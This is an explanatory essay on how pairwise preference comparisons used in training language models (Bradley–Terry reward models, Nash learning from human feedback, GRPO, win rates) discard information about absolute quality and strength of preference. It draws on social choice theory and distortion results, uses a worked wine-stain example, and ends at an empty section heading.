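# What is lost by modeling helpfulness as zero-sum competition between responses

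## How comparing responses turns helpfulness into a zero-sum game

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly by asking people or other language models which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A response here means anything the model sends back, including a refusal. Developers then adjust the model to produce more responses like the winners, and public leaderboards use the same kind of comparison to rank models. Because each comparison has one winner and one loser, a gain for one response is a loss for the other, regardless of how much either helped the person who asked.

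Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool sweater, and count getting no answer, which leaves the stain in place, as worth 0. In one pair of responses, both recommend cool water and a mild detergent, and one adds that the user should blot rather than rub. Both help, and they are worth 8 and 7 to the user. In another pair, one response recommends a boiling wash, which shrinks the sweater, and the other recommends chlorine bleach, which dissolves wool. These are worth minus 7 and minus 8, so the user would be better off with no answer than with either.

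The usual statistical model of such choices cannot tell the two pairs apart. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the values above are the scores r, the difference is 1 in both pairs, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will pick the advice to blot over the alternative, and that the same number will pick the boiling wash over the bleach.

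### From a verdict to a trained model

Training on comparisons usually follows a stage in which the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) attributes the switch to the fact that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Each comparison is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. The paper's running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. In this case the preferred answer was right and the other was wrong, but the label would be the same if both models had named Ramaphosa and the rater had merely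 liked GPT-4's manner.

Raters often give more information than the final label records. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes scales that run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so raters must choose. Developers then usually keep only which response won. Meta included the size of the preference as a margin in the training formula for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had raters rank four to nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine breaks down into 36 pairs. Lambert also warns that the "chosen" response is often not correct in any absolute sense. A model can still learn from the comparison, even though every response may be wrong.

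The developer then replaces a language model's output layer with one that produces a single score, and trains this reward model on the labeled pairs. For each pair, the training loss is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which shrinks as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. The zero-sum pattern already appears in the gradient of this loss, which pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with equal strength.

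*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives one derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula. It assumes that a rater perceives each response's score plus some random error and picks the response with the larger total, and that the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Score differences are therefore measured relative to the size of the raters' errors, but the scores have no fixed zero. Adding 1,000 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the score differences, the predicted choices and the loss unchanged. The paper notes that the data determine a unique reward function only if the reward of some reference action is already known. In the sweater case, giving no answer could be that reference, with a reward of 0, if raters had some way to choose it. A reward model will still output a number for the boiling wash,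 perhaps a positive one, but the comparisons did not determine its sign.

The last step trains the policy, which is the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses for each prompt. In the standard setup the developer looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. The best policy under this objective has a known form: it gives each response a probability proportional to

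(its probability under the starting model) × e^(r/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The missing zero drops out here too, because a constant added to every r multiplies every term by the same factor and cancels. Let the starting model have only the two responses of a pair, equally likely, and set β to 1. Training on the good pair yields a policy that recommends blotting 73 percent of the time. Training on the bad pair yields one that recommends the boiling wash 73 percent of the time. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy straight from the pairs, but it solves the same problem and gives the same answer.

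### The preference game

So far the contest has been a matter of labels and differences. In a paper first posted in December 2023, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, made it a game in the technical sense. They dropped the reward model and trained a model that reads both responses and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer one to the other. The game rests on one property of that prediction. Show a rater y and y′ and require a choice. Either y wins or y′ wins, never both and never neither, so

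P(y beats y′) + P(y′ beats y) = 1.

In any comparison, the two responses' chances of winning add up to 1, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls the constant-sum identity. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies it because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. Preferences that no set of scores could produce also satisfy it, such as when a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The identity still holds with ties if each response gets half a win.

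When policies π and π′ each draw a response to the same prompt and a rater chooses between them, the shares of comparisons they win still add up to 1 after averaging over many prompts and draws. Munos and colleagues therefore set up a two-player game in which each player submits a policy and receives as its payoff the probability that raters prefer its response. If one player earns 0.73, the other earns 0.27, and any increase in one payoff lowers the other by the same amount.

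Strictly, that is a constant-sum game. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) score preferences from −1 to 1 instead, so that 0.73 and 0.27 become 0.46 and −0.46 and the payoffs sum to zero. The change of scale doesn't affect how anyone should play, and researchers use both names. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't change the total either. In the version that Munos and colleagues solve, each player's own penalty is subtracted from its payoff and the opponent's is added, so the penalties cancel when the payoffs are summed.

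The solution they seek is a policy with the best possible worst case:

π* = the policy that maximizes, over π, the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

No policy can guarantee itself a win rate above one half, because an opponent can always copy it. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, some policy does guarantee one half. This policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time, is called the Nash policy, the von Neumann winner or the minimax winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without the penalty, the Nash policy spreads its probability over several responses exactly when no single response wins a majority against every other. If the only available answers to the sweater question are the boiling wash and the bleach, the Nash policy recommends the boiling wash every time because it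 beats the bleach, even though it ruins the sweater.

Researchers also commonly evaluate policies by the game's payoff, the win rate, which is the share of comparisons a policy wins against a stated opponent. This rate depends heavily on the opponent, so no single win rate measures a policy's quality on its own. Munos and colleagues trained several policies to summarize text and had Google's PaLM 2 model judge every pairing. One of their policies won 98.2 percent of comparisons with the starting model. It won 83.7 percent against a policy trained only to beat the starting model, and 59.8 percent against a conventionally trained one.

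Every policy scores exactly one half against itself, because two responses drawn from the same policy are interchangeable and each is equally likely to be preferred. In the results table from Munos and colleagues, every diagonal entry is 0.500, including those for the untrained starting model and the best policy.

Several training methods work by self-play. Swamy and colleagues prove that a single policy can find the solution of the game by playing against itself. They sample several attempts from the current policy, compare them, and reward each attempt with its share of wins. Comparing four attempts in all six pairings gives six wins to hand out, whether the attempts are superb or dreadful. The policy may therefore improve greatly while its average score stays at one half. To see any improvement, the developer has to compare the policy with an outside opponent. In *Self-Play Preference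 Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model in rounds of self-play and reported a final win rate of 28.5 percent against GPT-4-Turbo, over 11 points higher than at the start. This win rate can show improvement because GPT-4-Turbo stayed fixed, but it doesn't measure how either model's responses compare with no response.

### Scores relative to a group

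Comparison also enters where nobody compared anything. Much recent training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model samples a group of G responses to one prompt, 64 of them in DeepSeek's experiments, and each response receives a reward r. The training signal for response i, its advantage, is the reward minus the group's average:

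A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G).

DeepSeek also divided by the group's standard deviation, which a later variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out. With or without the division, the advantages always sum to zero, because the rewards add up to G times their mean and the formula subtracts that mean G times. The good sweater pair has a mean of 7.5 and the bad pair has a mean of −7.5, but the advantages in both pairs are +0.5 and −0.5.

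*DeepSeekMath* presents this as a good fit for reward models, since they learn from comparisons. But GRPO does the same with absolute rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the case where a program awards each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If one response in four is right, its advantage is +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

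Under GRPO, all responses can still get better together, because training pushes up the average reward. Subtracting the group's average, without also dividing by the standard deviation, leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and is meant to make the estimate less noisy. DeepSeek's own model, trained with GRPO on scores from a learned reward model, went from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on a benchmark of competition mathematics. When a program checks the answers instead, the rewards are based on whether each response is right or wrong, even though the advantages within each group sum to zero. A reward model trained only on comparisons does not measure whether a response is good at all.

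### Three meanings of "zero-sum"

People who call preference training zero-sum may have any of three things in mind, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The labeling format is one source of the zero-sum structure. Each comparison yields a winner and a loser, and the record does not show whether the rater liked both or neither. Developers could ask raters for something else. They can also impose the same format on absolute scores afterwards, as they do with the group-relative advantage.

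The developer also chooses a solution concept, meaning what to compute from the labels, and the pairwise format doesn't dictate that choice. The Nash policy solves a constant-sum game. Conventional training fits Bradley–Terry scores to the same labels and maximizes them without an opponent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also uses pairwise preferences but treats the problem as a sequential game, in which one policy moves before the other.

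The remaining meaning is a claim about the world, that helpfulness itself is a contest in which one response can serve the user better only if another serves the user worse. Neither the format nor the game implies this, and the good sweater pair contradicts it. Munos and colleagues do not need the claim, since their payoff is a probability of preference and not a benefit to anybody. But the meanings are easy to confuse. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, write that in the two-player zero-sum game "alignment reduces to finding the Nash equilibrium". Their theorems are about how fast an algorithm finds that equilibrium, and they hold whether or not finding it counts as alignment. Whether the resulting policy is helpful depends on what the payoffs leave out.

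Comparing responses can lose three kinds of information. The level of a response is how good it is measured from a fixed zero point, such as giving no answer. It distinguishes a pair of responses scoring 8 and 7 from a pair scoring −7 and −8. Strength of preference is how much better one response is than another, which requires a unit but no zero point. A single win-or-lose label doesn't record it, although many labels on the same pair can recover some of it from how often raters disagree. An externality is the effect of one response on the value of the other responses in its group. If the user sees both responses, a warning that bleach dissolves wool makes the bleach advice next to it far less dangerous, and a second copy of good advice adds almost nothing to the first. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent these effects because it gives each response one score that stays the same whatever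 appears beside it.

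## The case for judging responses only against each other

A developer can accept that comparisons lose all three kinds of information and still judge responses only against each other. If the only evidence is which response beat which, any other information in a score has to come from an assumption. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) formalizes this argument and proves that, from comparisons alone, the only defensible score for a model is some form of win rate.

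### The win-rate theorem

A developer who collects preference pairs picks the prompts and the models that supply the responses, so only the raters' choices carry information about quality. Zhang and Ranganath consider every rule that takes a model, a set of prompts, the raters' preferences and a specified opponent (the "anchor") and returns a single number. They require two things of such a rule.

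Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt, the model always gives response y, and the anchor always gives response y₀. It requires the model's score to equal h(P(y beats y₀)) for some strictly increasing function h, so a response that wins more often gets a higher score. A rule without this property could give the highest score to a model that always produces the response raters reject.

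Prevalence-consistency requires that if a model behaves like model 1 with probability a and like model 2 with probability 1 − a, its score is a times the score of model 1 plus (1 − a) times the score of model 2. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of anchors. Each comparison then counts in proportion to how often it would come up, so responses a model almost never gives cannot determine its score.

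Only one family of rules meets both requirements:

score = the average of h(P(y beats y₀)) over the prompts, the model's responses y and the anchor's responses y₀.

The proof breaks any model, anchor and set of prompts down into single responses to single prompts. Preference-consistency determines the score of each piece, and prevalence-consistency determines how the scores add up. When h(p) = p, the result is the ordinary win rate.

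Several common measures fail the test. Developers often check how many stored preference pairs a model ranks correctly, but the model may rarely produce the responses in those pairs. Average reward passes only if the Bradley–Terry model is true, in which case it equals, up to a constant, the win rate with h(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The Bradley–Terry model restricts how people choose. If 60 percent of raters prefer A to B and 70 percent prefer B to C, it implies that about 78 percent prefer A to C, but the actual share may be different.

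The theorem shows what a developer can compute from comparisons without further assumptions, but it doesn't show that win rate measures helpfulness. A developer who also knows the outcome, such as whether the sweater survived, is free to use that. Prevalence-consistency is also a stronger condition than it looks. It rules out scoring a model by, say, its worst tenth of prompts, so someone who cares most about rare disasters would reject it.

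### When comparisons find the best response

Suppose that all users value responses on one common scale, that raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and that the assistant has to send something. Comparisons then lose a lot of information but still identify the best response. Let y* be the response with the highest score r. Under Bradley–Terry, a response y beats the anchor's response y₀ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y₀)). Since σ and h are both increasing, y* also has the highest value of h(P(y beats y₀)), whatever y₀ is. Zhang and Ranganath use this to prove that, although a policy's win rate depends on its opponent, under these conditions every win-rate objective has the same optimal policies, for every anchor and every h.

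The lack of a zero point does no harm here either. An assistant that must recommend either the boiling wash or the bleach should recommend the boiling wash, and knowing their exact values wouldn't change that. How good the options are in absolute terms affects the decision only if the assistant may do something else, such as decline to answer.

Developers nearly always train with a penalty for straying from the starting model, and the penalty makes the choice of h matter. Suppose the two responses in the good sweater pair are equally likely at the start, the starting model is the anchor, and the penalty strength is 1. Maximizing average reward then gives a policy that recommends blotting 73 percent of the time, compared with only 56 percent for maximizing the ordinary win rate, because win rate compresses large differences in score.

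In practice, other problems may matter much more than this one. Zhang and Ranganath trained a small open model, Pythia-2.8B, on two preference datasets with three versions of h, four penalty strengths and three ways of estimating preferences. No version of h was consistently best. How far training had reduced the loss predicted the final win rate better than any design choice did. They also show that direct preference optimization can reduce its loss while the win rate falls, and they recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by win rate.

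### Preferences that go in a circle

A common scale rules out a pattern of preferences that arises easily in a varied population. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the best way to spend a Sunday. Suppose the responses recommend a hike, a book or television, and 100 raters rank them as follows.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
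|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Hike | Book | Television |
| 35 | Book | Television | Hike |
| 25 | Television | Hike | Book |

Each rater ranks the responses consistently, yet the hike beats the book by 65 to 35, the book beats television by 75 to 25, and television beats the hike by 60 to 40. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions, calls this a Condorcet cycle. No response is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that beats every other response by majority.

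A reward model still has to score the three responses on a single scale. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a free choice of score for each response, fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda score, the average share of comparisons a response wins against a randomly drawn candidate. If raters see the three pairs equally often, the book wins 55 percent of its comparisons, the hike 52.5 percent and television 42.5 percent. Conventional training without a penalty would therefore produce a model that recommends the book every time, although 65 raters in 100 would rather have the hike. The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer collected. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* points out that if nobody compares the first response in such a cycle with the third, the reward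 model puts the first on top, and that leaving out a different pair puts a different response on top.

The Nash policy recommends the hike 50 percent of the time, television 30 percent and the book 20 percent. In a three-way cycle like this one, each response's probability equals the margin between the other two: the hike gets 0.50 because the book beats television by 75 to 25. Against an opponent that always recommends the hike, the policy wins

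0.50 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.50

of the comparisons, and the same sum against the book or television also comes to one half. The book, which conventional training would always recommend, gets the smallest share. Collecting some pairs more often than others doesn't change the answer, as long as the developer estimates each preference accurately.

Social choice theorists had this solution long before language models existed, and they call it a maximal lottery. A lottery assigns a probability to each option, and a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average. Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026), and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984. Fishburn's payoff is 2P − 1, which is the preference game's payoff rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For a single prompt with finitely many responses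 and no penalty, the Nash policy and the maximal lottery are the same.

The camp can therefore borrow decades of results about voting. When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks it with certainty. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with conventional training, using an example in which five people choose a color. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the other colors three to two, but red wins the Borda count, with 7 points to blue's 6, because nobody ranks it last. Blue would have won that count if green were not on the list, so an option that nobody ranks first changes the result. The maximal lottery picks blue either way. It also handles exact duplicates well, which matters because language models produce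 many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues caution that near-duplicates can still shift the lottery, however close the copies are.

Blue may not be the better answer, because the two people who rank it last might loathe it while the other three might barely care. The Borda count and the maximal lottery both use the same comparisons, which don't record how much anyone cares.

The Nash policy's guarantee against every opponent also weakens in practice, because adding the usual penalty changes the game. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues stress that the solution of the changed game no longer guarantees a win rate of at least one half. They solve the penalized game, use the solution as the new starting model and repeat, which provably leads to the original Nash policy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way won over 60 percent of comparisons against each rival training method they tried.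 Even the original guarantee holds only for the population whose preferences went into the game. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which ranks whole models this way, gives an example in which one model beats all others among English-speaking users, while another language group's preferences lead to a mixture of models. Small changes in the balance between the groups can then considerably change the probabilities that the lottery assigns to each model.

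### How much average value comparisons give up

Social choice theorists measure the cost of ignoring how much people care by a ratio they call distortion. Let the utility of a response be its value to a particular user, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

distortion = (highest average utility that any policy could reach) / (average utility of the policy that the method produces),

taken in the worst case over possible populations of users. A method with distortion 1 loses nothing, and a method with distortion 2 may deliver only half of what was possible.

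In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated this ratio for the main training methods. In their model, users have different utilities u, and each user picks response y over y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))). β measures how reliably users pick the response that is better for them, and is unrelated to the penalty strength, which researchers also call β. At β = 4.6, a user choosing between the best and the worst possible response picks the worst 1% of the time.

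With enough data, the Nash policy has a distortion of

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. It comes to 1.08 at β = 1, to 2.34 at β = 4.6 and to 5 at β = 10. At β = 4.6, the Nash policy thus delivers at least 43 percent of the best possible average utility.

The proof uses the game directly. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Although σ is a curve, straight lines bound it: for utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

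σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

We put the Nash policy's response in place of u and the best policy's response in place of v, and average over users. The left side can't be negative, so the Nash policy's average utility is at least 4ℓ times the best policy's. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which is the formula above.

No method can guarantee a better ratio when each user makes a single comparison. To see why, consider a constructed population with β = 4.6. For about 19 users in 100, one specialist response is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. For the remaining 81, the specialist response is worth 0 and each of the others is worth 0.1. The first group almost always chooses the specialist response, while the second votes against it only 61 percent of the time because the responses differ so little in value to them. As a result, every pair of responses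 splits the users 50 to 50. The specialist response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but the comparisons give no way to tell them apart. With many responses to choose from, any method will most likely miss the specialist one.

Proponents can fairly claim from this that the Nash policy achieves as much average utility as single comparisons allow. But the unavoidable loss grows with β, that is, as users become more reliable. Users who err often when the difference between two responses is small and seldom when it is large reveal something about its size through their errors. If they almost never err, that information is lost, and their choices show only which response is better. The size of the difference would then have to be learned some other way, such as from what users would pay to get one response instead of the other.

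Conventional training does worse than the Nash policy. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model, grows at least in proportion to β, about twice as fast as for the Nash policy, and at most with β². Direct preference optimization has the same distortion. If the policy must also stay close to the starting model, the distortion of both methods can grow exponentially in β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare it has no upper limit. The exponential case arises when the responses that raters compared differ greatly from those the starting model tends to give. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", using an analysis that focuses on this mismatch and caps rewards. Haghtalab is an author of both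 papers, so the dispute is more about how typical the bad cases are than about the mathematics.

The claim that nothing beats the Nash policy is limited to one comparison per user. In the constructed population, someone who picks the specialist response once will probably pick it again if they belong to the minority, but probably won't if they belong to the majority. A method that links two answers from the same person can use this difference. For users who make two or more comparisons, Gölz and colleagues prove their lower bound only for methods that give little probability to a response that loses to every other by majority. Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that, under certain structural assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole mix of preference types. Developers can therefore learn more about strength of preference from comparisons than they usually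 do, without asking for ratings.

The absolute level of utility is harder to recover. A ratio of utilities only makes sense relative to a zero, and the analysis sets one by assuming that no response is worth less than 0. That assumption excludes the bad sweater pair. One could set the worst response to 0 and shift the others up, but then achieving 43 percent of the best average utility would not show whether users were better off than with no answer.

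A recent extension reduces the loss by giving different answers to different people. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) consider assistants that know something about their users, such as their settings or past instructions. Their method takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and trains one policy that adapts its answers to the groups each user belongs to. They prove that it achieves the same ratio of about β/2 for every group at once, each measured against the best single lottery for that group. The data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group shrinks. When the members of a group share a favorite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership identified the specialist's supporters in the constructed population,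 the policy could give them the specialist response and everyone else another one, for an average utility of 0.27, while no single lottery could exceed 0.19.

They also tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. The training data contained only comparisons, one simulated for each person, but the researchers needed absolute ratings, which they had held back, to measure how satisfied each group would be. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under the ordinary Nash policy.

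### Canceling the noise that responses share

Economists who study pay have a different reason for preferring comparisons. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 that a firm can get the same effort from workers by paying them for rank as by paying them for output. Rank has an advantage if workers dislike risk and the same shocks affect all of them. A salesperson may sell little because the economy is weak, and comparing salespeople in the same economy removes that bad luck from their pay. Bengt Holmström generalized the point in 1982, showing that a firm should consider the results of a worker's peers to the extent that those results reveal conditions they share.

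Ratings of responses have shared conditions too. Write a rating as

s = q + c + e,

where q is the quality of the response, c is whatever affects all ratings of that prompt by that rater, such as a difficult question or a strict rater, and e is noise specific to the response. Subtract the ratings of two responses to the same prompt by the same rater and c disappears:

s₁ − s₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (e₁ − e₂).

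Suppose c has a variance of 9 and e a variance of 1. If a different rater judges each response, the difference between their ratings has a noise variance of 20, because each rating has its own c and e. If one rater judges both, c cancels and the noise variance is 2. The same reasoning supports subtracting the group average in GRPO, since a hard prompt lowers the reward of every response in its group.

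Holmström's analysis also limits the argument, because it finds no value in competition itself. Without shared noise, a comparison only adds the peer's luck to the worker's own. In the example, if c is removed, a single rating has a noise variance of 1, and the difference between two ratings has a noise variance of 2. The argument also doesn't favor recording only the winner. When a firm can measure output, ranking discards information that the difference from the peers' average would keep. For responses, this favors asking one rater to score both and then subtracting the scores, which preserves some information about how strongly the rater prefers one.

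Subtraction also removes shared quality along with shared noise, such as the rater's strictness. If both responses would ruin the sweater, the difference between their scores won't show it. This is less of a problem for a firm, which uses comparisons to set pay and checks its profits to see how the business is doing. A developer who has only comparisons has no equivalent measure. Contests also give workers a reason to sabotage one another, a harm that the formula leaves out.

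### Preference games that depart from constant sum

Not all researchers who work with comparisons insist on the constant-sum game. Some have changed the order of play, others have changed how players value uncertain outcomes, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also mentions games with more than two players.

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, a leader responds first, and a follower sees that response before giving its own. Without penalties the payoffs still add up to 1, so the game is still constant-sum, but the leader no longer needs to randomize. In the Sunday example, the leader recommends the hike because its worst win rate, 40 percent against television, is higher than the worst for the book (35 percent) or television (25 percent). The follower then recommends television. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the follower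 consistently beat both conventionally trained policies and Nash policies, while the leader did about as well as the Nash policy. A user who rejects the first response can ask for the follower's, which now depends on the first. However, the follower's payoff comes from beating the first response and doesn't account for whether the two are useful together.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, from May 2026, addresses policies that win often on average but fail badly in some cases. It replaces the average payoff with a risk measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight, which generally breaks the zero-sum structure. Suppose one player gains 0 or 1 on a coin flip and the other loses the same amount. Their payoffs always cancel. But if each player values the game at their own worst outcome, the first values it at 0 and the second at −1, for a total of −1. The paper proves that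 a constant-sum relation still holds between the two players' risk-adjusted payoffs for each response, so a single policy can still train against itself. In its experiments, the policies became safer with no statistically significant drop in win rate. Extra weight on bad outcomes conflicts with prevalence-consistency, so anyone who adopts this game must give up part of the argument for win rate.

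Zhang and Ranganath propose a change that their theorem permits. If h is the logarithm, each player's payoff is the average of log P instead of P. The total is then no longer constant. In an even contest each player gets −0.69, for a total of −1.39, while a contest that one side wins 90 percent of the time gives −0.11 and −2.30, for a total of −2.41. A player also gains far more by raising its chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent than from 80 to 90. Zhang and Ranganath see no reason to privilege the game that Munos and colleagues chose, since aligning a model to preferences is "not inherently a constant sum endeavor", and they list other kinds of games as a direction for research. But a logarithmic payoff still depends only on the probability of winning. It gives −0.31 to the advice to blot and −1.31 to the advice it beats, and the same two payoffs to the boiling wash and the bleach.

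## The case for measuring how good a response is

Win rate, the Nash policy and the logarithmic payoff all start from a rater's choice between two responses. Researchers who want to measure quality object to that starting point. Their argument predates language models, as economists and voting theorists have long debated whether a collective decision should depend on anything besides people's rankings.

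The usual form of this debate comes from the economist Amartya Sen, whose *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* (2011) distinguishes procedures by the information they use and the information they have to ignore. Majority voting, for example, uses people's votes but ignores their wealth, their social standing and how strongly they hold their preferences.

### Why Arrow's theorem needs rankings

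Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking while meeting five mild conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the rule must work for every combination of rankings, produce a complete and consistent order, follow unanimous preferences and have no dictator. It must also rank any two options based only on how people rank those two.

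*Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) gives a short proof of a weaker version, which adds conditions such as treating all voters alike and all options alike. Because third options don't matter, the rule can settle each pair separately. K. O. May proved that majority rule is the only method for two options that meets the added conditions. But majority rule can rank options in a circle, as it did with the hike, the book and television, so it doesn't always produce a consistent order.

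Scores remove this obstacle. Suppose the 100 raters in the Sunday example had scored each suggestion from 0 to 10.

| Raters | Hike | Book | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 35 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 5.9 | 6.6 | 4.45 |

Each group ranks the suggestions as before, but average scores can't form a cycle, and the book has the highest average. Removing television doesn't change the other two averages if the raters keep their scores for the book and the hike. Some other scores with the same rankings would put the hike first, so the scores contain information that the rankings lack.

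Numbers alone don't get around Arrow's theorem, however. As Sen (1999) stressed in a Nobel lecture, the impossibility remains if each person has a numerical scale of their own and nobody can compare one scale with another. If one point from the 40 hikers is worth three points from anyone else, the hike overtakes the book. The raters have to share some part of the scale, and the encyclopedia separates three things that they might share:

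- If people can compare how well off they are, a rule can favor the option whose worst-off person does best.
- If they share a unit, so that one person's gain is comparable with another's loss, a rule can add up gains and losses, as utilitarians do.
- If they share only a zero, a rule can count how many people an option leaves below it and pick the option with the fewest.

Any one of these is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. A shared unit lets us compare how strong preferences are, and a shared zero lets us tell the helpful sweater advice from the harmful.

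### Ballots that record more than a ranking

Under approval voting, each voter marks every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. A thumbs-up button under each response would work the same way. Under score voting, voters give each option a number, and the option with the highest total or average wins. Under majority judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki devised, voters grade each option in words such as Excellent, Good or Poor, and the option with the best median grade wins. If two options have the same median, their grades are compared progressively further from the middle until they differ.

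Averaging makes sense only if every point on the scale represents the same difference in quality. Balinski and Laraki point out that in diving, an increase from 9 to 9.5 is much rarer than one from 4.5 to 5. Danish schools chose the marks 12, 10, 7, 4, 2 and 0 to try to make each point represent the same difference. A median depends only on the order of the grades, which is one reason Balinski and Laraki prefer it.

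Grading also gathers evidence about options that few people would put first. In 2020, Paris adopted a method of this family for its participatory budget, with four grades from "J'adore" ("I love it") to "Je ne suis pas convaincu" ("I'm not convinced"). According to *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023), every project received at least 1,000 grades, whereas several had received fewer than a hundred votes under the earlier system.

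### The domination paradox

Balinski and Laraki argue that majority rule can fail even with only two options, where most voting theorists regard it as beyond dispute. Suppose three judges grade two responses from 0 to 6.

| Judge | Response A | Response B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | B |

B wins by two votes to one. Yet if we sort the grades from best to worst, A has 6, 4 and 2, while B has 5, 3 and 1, so A's grade is higher at every position. Balinski and Laraki say that A's grades dominate B's, and they call B's victory the domination paradox.

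The argument assumes that the judges count equally, so it doesn't matter which judge gave which grade. We can then reassign the grades so that one judge gives A a 6 and B a 5, another gives them 4 and 3, and the last gives them 2 and 1. Now every judge prefers A, though each response has the same grades as before. Methods that use only comparisons have the same problem. With only these two responses, the Nash policy always gives B, and the Bradley–Terry model gives B the higher score.

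Approval voting doesn't reliably avoid the paradox. *Electoral reform* (Laraki, 2022) lists it among the methods that suffer from it. B again wins by two to one if each judge approves only the response they prefer, but A wins by two to one if all three approve any response that deserves a 4 or more. Approval voting therefore avoids the paradox here only if the judges apply the same standard.

There is less real-world evidence for the paradox. In a poll before the French presidential election of 2012, voters graded the candidates. In the 737 ballots that Balinski and Laraki analyzed, François Hollande's grades dominated Nicolas Sarkozy's. They constructed a way of distributing those same grades among voters that would have given Sarkozy a majority of 59.57 to 26.19 percent, with the rest rejecting both. That distribution was hypothetical, and Hollande won the actual runoff by 51.6 to 48.4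 percent. An example closer to a real case is a Paris jury in 2015, in which six judges graded six students applying for doctoral fellowships. Two students received identical sets of grades, but a majority vote would have put one of them ahead, with two judges for, one against and three indifferent.

### The majoritarian reply

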